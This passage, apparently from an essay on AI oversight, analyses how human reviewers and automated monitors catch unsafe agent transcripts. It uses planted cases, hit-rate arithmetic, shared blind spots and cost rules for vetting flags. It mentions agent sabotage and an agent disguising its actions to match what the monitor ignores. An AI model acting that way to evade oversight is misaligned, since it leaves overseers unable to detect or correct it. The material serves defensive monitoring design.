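Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). The feedback may have taught them to check better, though they had also had more practice. One participant said that learning of a failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Such suspicion improves scores, but it also makes tests overstate everyday performance.

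Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Their ratings were higher for defects they fixed (4.14) than for those they missed (3.49). Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference averaged 0.93 points. The ratings were informative mainly when the researchers compared each person's tasks with one another, so a team could give a second reader the cases that a reviewer rates as less thoroughly checked than usual.

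People also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of that time presumably went on repairing it, so the difference is weaker evidence for reading slowly than it seems.

The experiment resembles flag review in one important way, since code that passes its checks is much like a transcript the monitor hasn't flagged. But the participants were using the agent themselves, had no monitor and had little at stake. The results on difficulty are perhaps the most useful for anyone planning a test. The researchers hadn't noticed in their pilot that one task was so much harder than another. If a team planted nine easy cases for every hard one, its reviewers would score well, but the same reviewers would fail if the proportions were reversed.

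Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If the result holds up, catching a planted case might make a reviewer more careful with the next transcript, but not for much longer. The effect lasted longer in Manzey and colleagues' space capsule simulation.

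### What vetting flags can and can't add

Once a team knows the reviewer's hit rate, it can calculate how the reviewer affects the share of unsafe cases caught. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of unsafe cases and the reviewer escalates 70% of the correct flags. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. This is lower than either rate alone because the reviewer dismisses some correct flags and, by vetting only flags, can't find the cases the monitor missed.

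The reviewer does, however, remove most false alarms. If the monitor flags 1% of safe transcripts and the reviewer escalates 5% of those, the combined false alarm rate is 0.05%. In a set of 100,000 transcripts, 10 of them unsafe, the monitor alone would send investigators 1,009 cases, nine of them real. With the reviewer, they would get about 56 cases, six of them real. Vetting makes the investigators' workload manageable, but it loses about three of the real cases the monitor caught.

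The hit rate can rise only if someone looks at unflagged cases. If the same reviewer read all 100,000 transcripts separately and either the reviewer or the monitor could flag a case, an unsafe case would escape only if both missed it. Both would miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of unsafe cases, so together they would catch 97%.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this arithmetic to argue that a mediocre AI can still make a laboratory much safer. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, only 6% go unnoticed by both. The argument suits a laboratory, where the researcher is looking at the equipment anyway, but not flag review as companies practise it, where nobody looks at most of what the monitor passes. With the same two hit rates, a person and a monitor together catch 56% of hazards if the person reviews only what the monitor flags, and 94% if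 both check everything.

Both results also assume that the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are independent. Suppose half of unsafe cases are obvious and half are well disguised. The monitor and the reviewer both catch all the obvious cases, but the monitor catches 80% of the disguised ones and the reviewer catches 40%. Their average catch rates are still 90% and 70%.

| | If errors were independent | With the shared blind spot |
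|---|---|---|
| Reviewer vets the monitor's flags | 63% caught | 66% caught |
| Reviewer reads everything separately | 97% caught | 94% caught |

Vetting works slightly better than the multiplication suggests, because the cases the monitor flags are more often ones a person finds easy. But having a person read the unflagged transcripts helps less, and the share of cases that both miss rises from 3% to 6%. If the reviewer recognised only what the monitor had already caught, reading every unflagged transcript would find nothing.

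Reviewers and the monitor can share a blind spot because of the cases themselves, as here, or because of how the team works. Reviewers who read a summary written by the same kind of model as the monitor will tend to miss what that model overlooked. Those who know the monitor passed a transcript may copy its mistake, and Radpour considers such correlated errors the most dangerous kind.

Planted cases can show how much reviewers' errors overlap with the monitor's. The team gives reviewers unsafe transcripts with the monitor's output hidden, then compares their hit rate on the cases the monitor caught with their rate on the cases it missed. If the two rates are about equal, the errors are roughly independent. If reviewers do much worse on the cases the monitor missed, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, they are a poor backup for that monitor.

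### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), an effect usually considered small.

The average covers two opposite patterns. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because someone who is good at a task can tell which advice to ignore, while someone who is worse at it than the AI will often overrule correct advice.

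*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work with AI agents that find new experiments and add their results automatically. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the larger figure isn't clear evidence that combinations have got worse.

These averages don't mean that a company should take people out of flag review. Comparing a person and a monitor working together with the better of the two alone is unfair when one of them couldn't do the job alone, and nobody can read 100,000 transcripts. But the pattern suggests that a team should use its planted cases to check whether reviewers or the monitor are better at each kind of flag. If reviewers are better at recognising what a user meant to permit, having them vet those flags should help. A reviewer who can overrule the monitor on hidden weaknesses in code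 will probably do harm if the monitor is better at spotting them.

Breast screening is a more hopeful example, in which AI helps decide how much human attention each case gets. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers and had far fewer readings to do.

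In PRAIM, a study of routine screening in Germany, AI marked mammograms that looked clearly normal and raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists who used the AI found more cancers without calling back more women for further tests. But they chose when to use it, so the comparison is less reliable than MASAI's.

The screening results don't contradict the meta-analysis, because they compare the combination with radiologists working without AI. Neither study tested AI alone, which might have done better or worse than the combination. Sorting may not have produced the whole gain, because radiologists in MASAI could also see where the AI had marked high-risk images.

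PRAIM's alert is still worth copying. It came after the radiologist's judgement and pointed to a possible miss, so it could raise the hit rate in a way that vetting can't. In flag review, the monitor could show a second suspicious passage after the reviewer dismisses the first.

A company should be more careful about copying the way screening programmes give low-risk cases less review. Those programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers they miss, because the patient develops symptoms, but an agent's successful sabotage may never come to light. An agent that knew what the monitor ignores might also disguise its actions to match, which a tumour can't do.

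### What to automate and what to vet

The cost rule can show when it is worth having a reviewer vet a flag at all. There are three options. The team can leave the flag unread, have a reviewer vet it, or send it straight to investigators. In the earlier example, investigating a case cost ten times as much as reading it, and missing a real one cost 100 times as much as a needless investigation. Taking one needless investigation as the unit, p as the chance that the flag is correct and h as the reviewer's hit rate, and assuming that the reviewer escalates 5% of false flags, the expected costs are:

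- leaving it unread: 100p
- vetting it: 0.1 + 100p(1 − h) + 0.05(1 − p)
- escalating it unread: 1 − p

The cheapest option depends on how often that type of flag is correct and on how good the reviewer is.

| Cheapest option | Reviewer who catches 70% | Reviewer who catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unread | Below 0.21% correct | Below 0.16% correct |
| Have the reviewer vet it | 0.21% to 2.7% | 0.16% to 14% |
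| Escalate it unread | Above 2.7% | Above 14% |

Vetting is most useful for flags that are usually wrong but correct often enough to be worth checking. In the hypothetical pipeline, either reviewer would be well used on the unfiltered flags, of which 0.9% are correct. Vetting is less useful for the filtered flags, of which 13% are correct. The weaker reviewer would dismiss about two of the seven real cases among them, and sending all 57 flags straight to the investigators would cost less than a quarter as much. The stronger reviewer would be only just worth using.

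A team's most reliable flags aren't necessarily the ones that most need a person's approval. The team could escalate the reliable flags automatically and leave the judgement to investigators, who have more time for each case, but only if the investigators can handle the volume. The same reasoning supports automatic blocking where a wrong block does little harm and is easy to undo.

The boundaries depend on the reviewers' hit rate, which the team can learn only from planted cases. If the team has tested its reviewers on only 20 cases and they missed three, it can't tell which column of the table applies. It should then vet fewer and escalate more of the flags where a miss would be worst.

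### What to sample at random

Reading unflagged transcripts at random is a poor way to catch misconduct. If a reviewer with a 70% hit rate read 1% of the hypothetical monitor's unflagged transcripts, or nearly 1,000, the combined hit rate of monitor and reviewer would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Random reading is also a poor way to measure misses as rare as the one in 99,000 in that example.

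By the earlier figures, about 1.8 of the 952 flags that the filter discarded are real, so these transcripts are nearly 200 times as likely to be unsafe as unflagged ones. A team with time for only one extra kind of reading should sample the discarded flags.

Reading randomly chosen transcripts can turn up kinds of trouble that nobody thought to plant. For this, how the team picks transcripts matters more than how many it reads. Picking them by the monitor's confidence, for example, would hide its confident mistakes. When Anthropic checked the models that score its training runs and behavioural tests, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's score. They didn't find many important misses, but the company hasn't said how many transcripts they read, so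 the result offers only general reassurance.

Reviewers should read more wherever the monitor's past record may not apply, for example in a new agent's first weeks, after somebody changes the monitor or filter, or when agents start a new kind of work. The team can reduce the reading once planted cases and real investigations have shown how often the monitor errs there.

### Where nobody knows how the monitor errs

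The case for keeping human judgement is strongest for types of flag on which the monitor has no track record. To apply the cost rule, a team needs to know how often a type of flag is correct, and for a new type any figure is a guess. If the team automates the response anyway, it may stop collecting the evidence that would correct the guess, because nobody examines the cases handled automatically. A person who reads some of those cases creates a record. People can also notice that something is wrong without having a category for it, unlike the filter that discarded Anthropic's two job deletions.

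Having people review randomly chosen transcripts also helps, because an agent can't predict which ones they will read, though it might learn from experience which actions the monitor blocks.

People may also be bad at judging unfamiliar cases. Their error rate on these cases is as unknown as the monitor's, and participants in the programming experiment were confident about a task on which they fixed 8% of the defects. In the meta-analysis, people improved the result where they were better than the AI, but nobody can say in advance whether people or the monitor will be better at judging a new kind of misconduct. A team could sensibly have a person make the decision while the monitor records its own verdict, and plant cases of the new kind from the start. After about 60 planted cases, the team will know roughly how often the person and the monitor are each wrong and whether they miss the same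 things.
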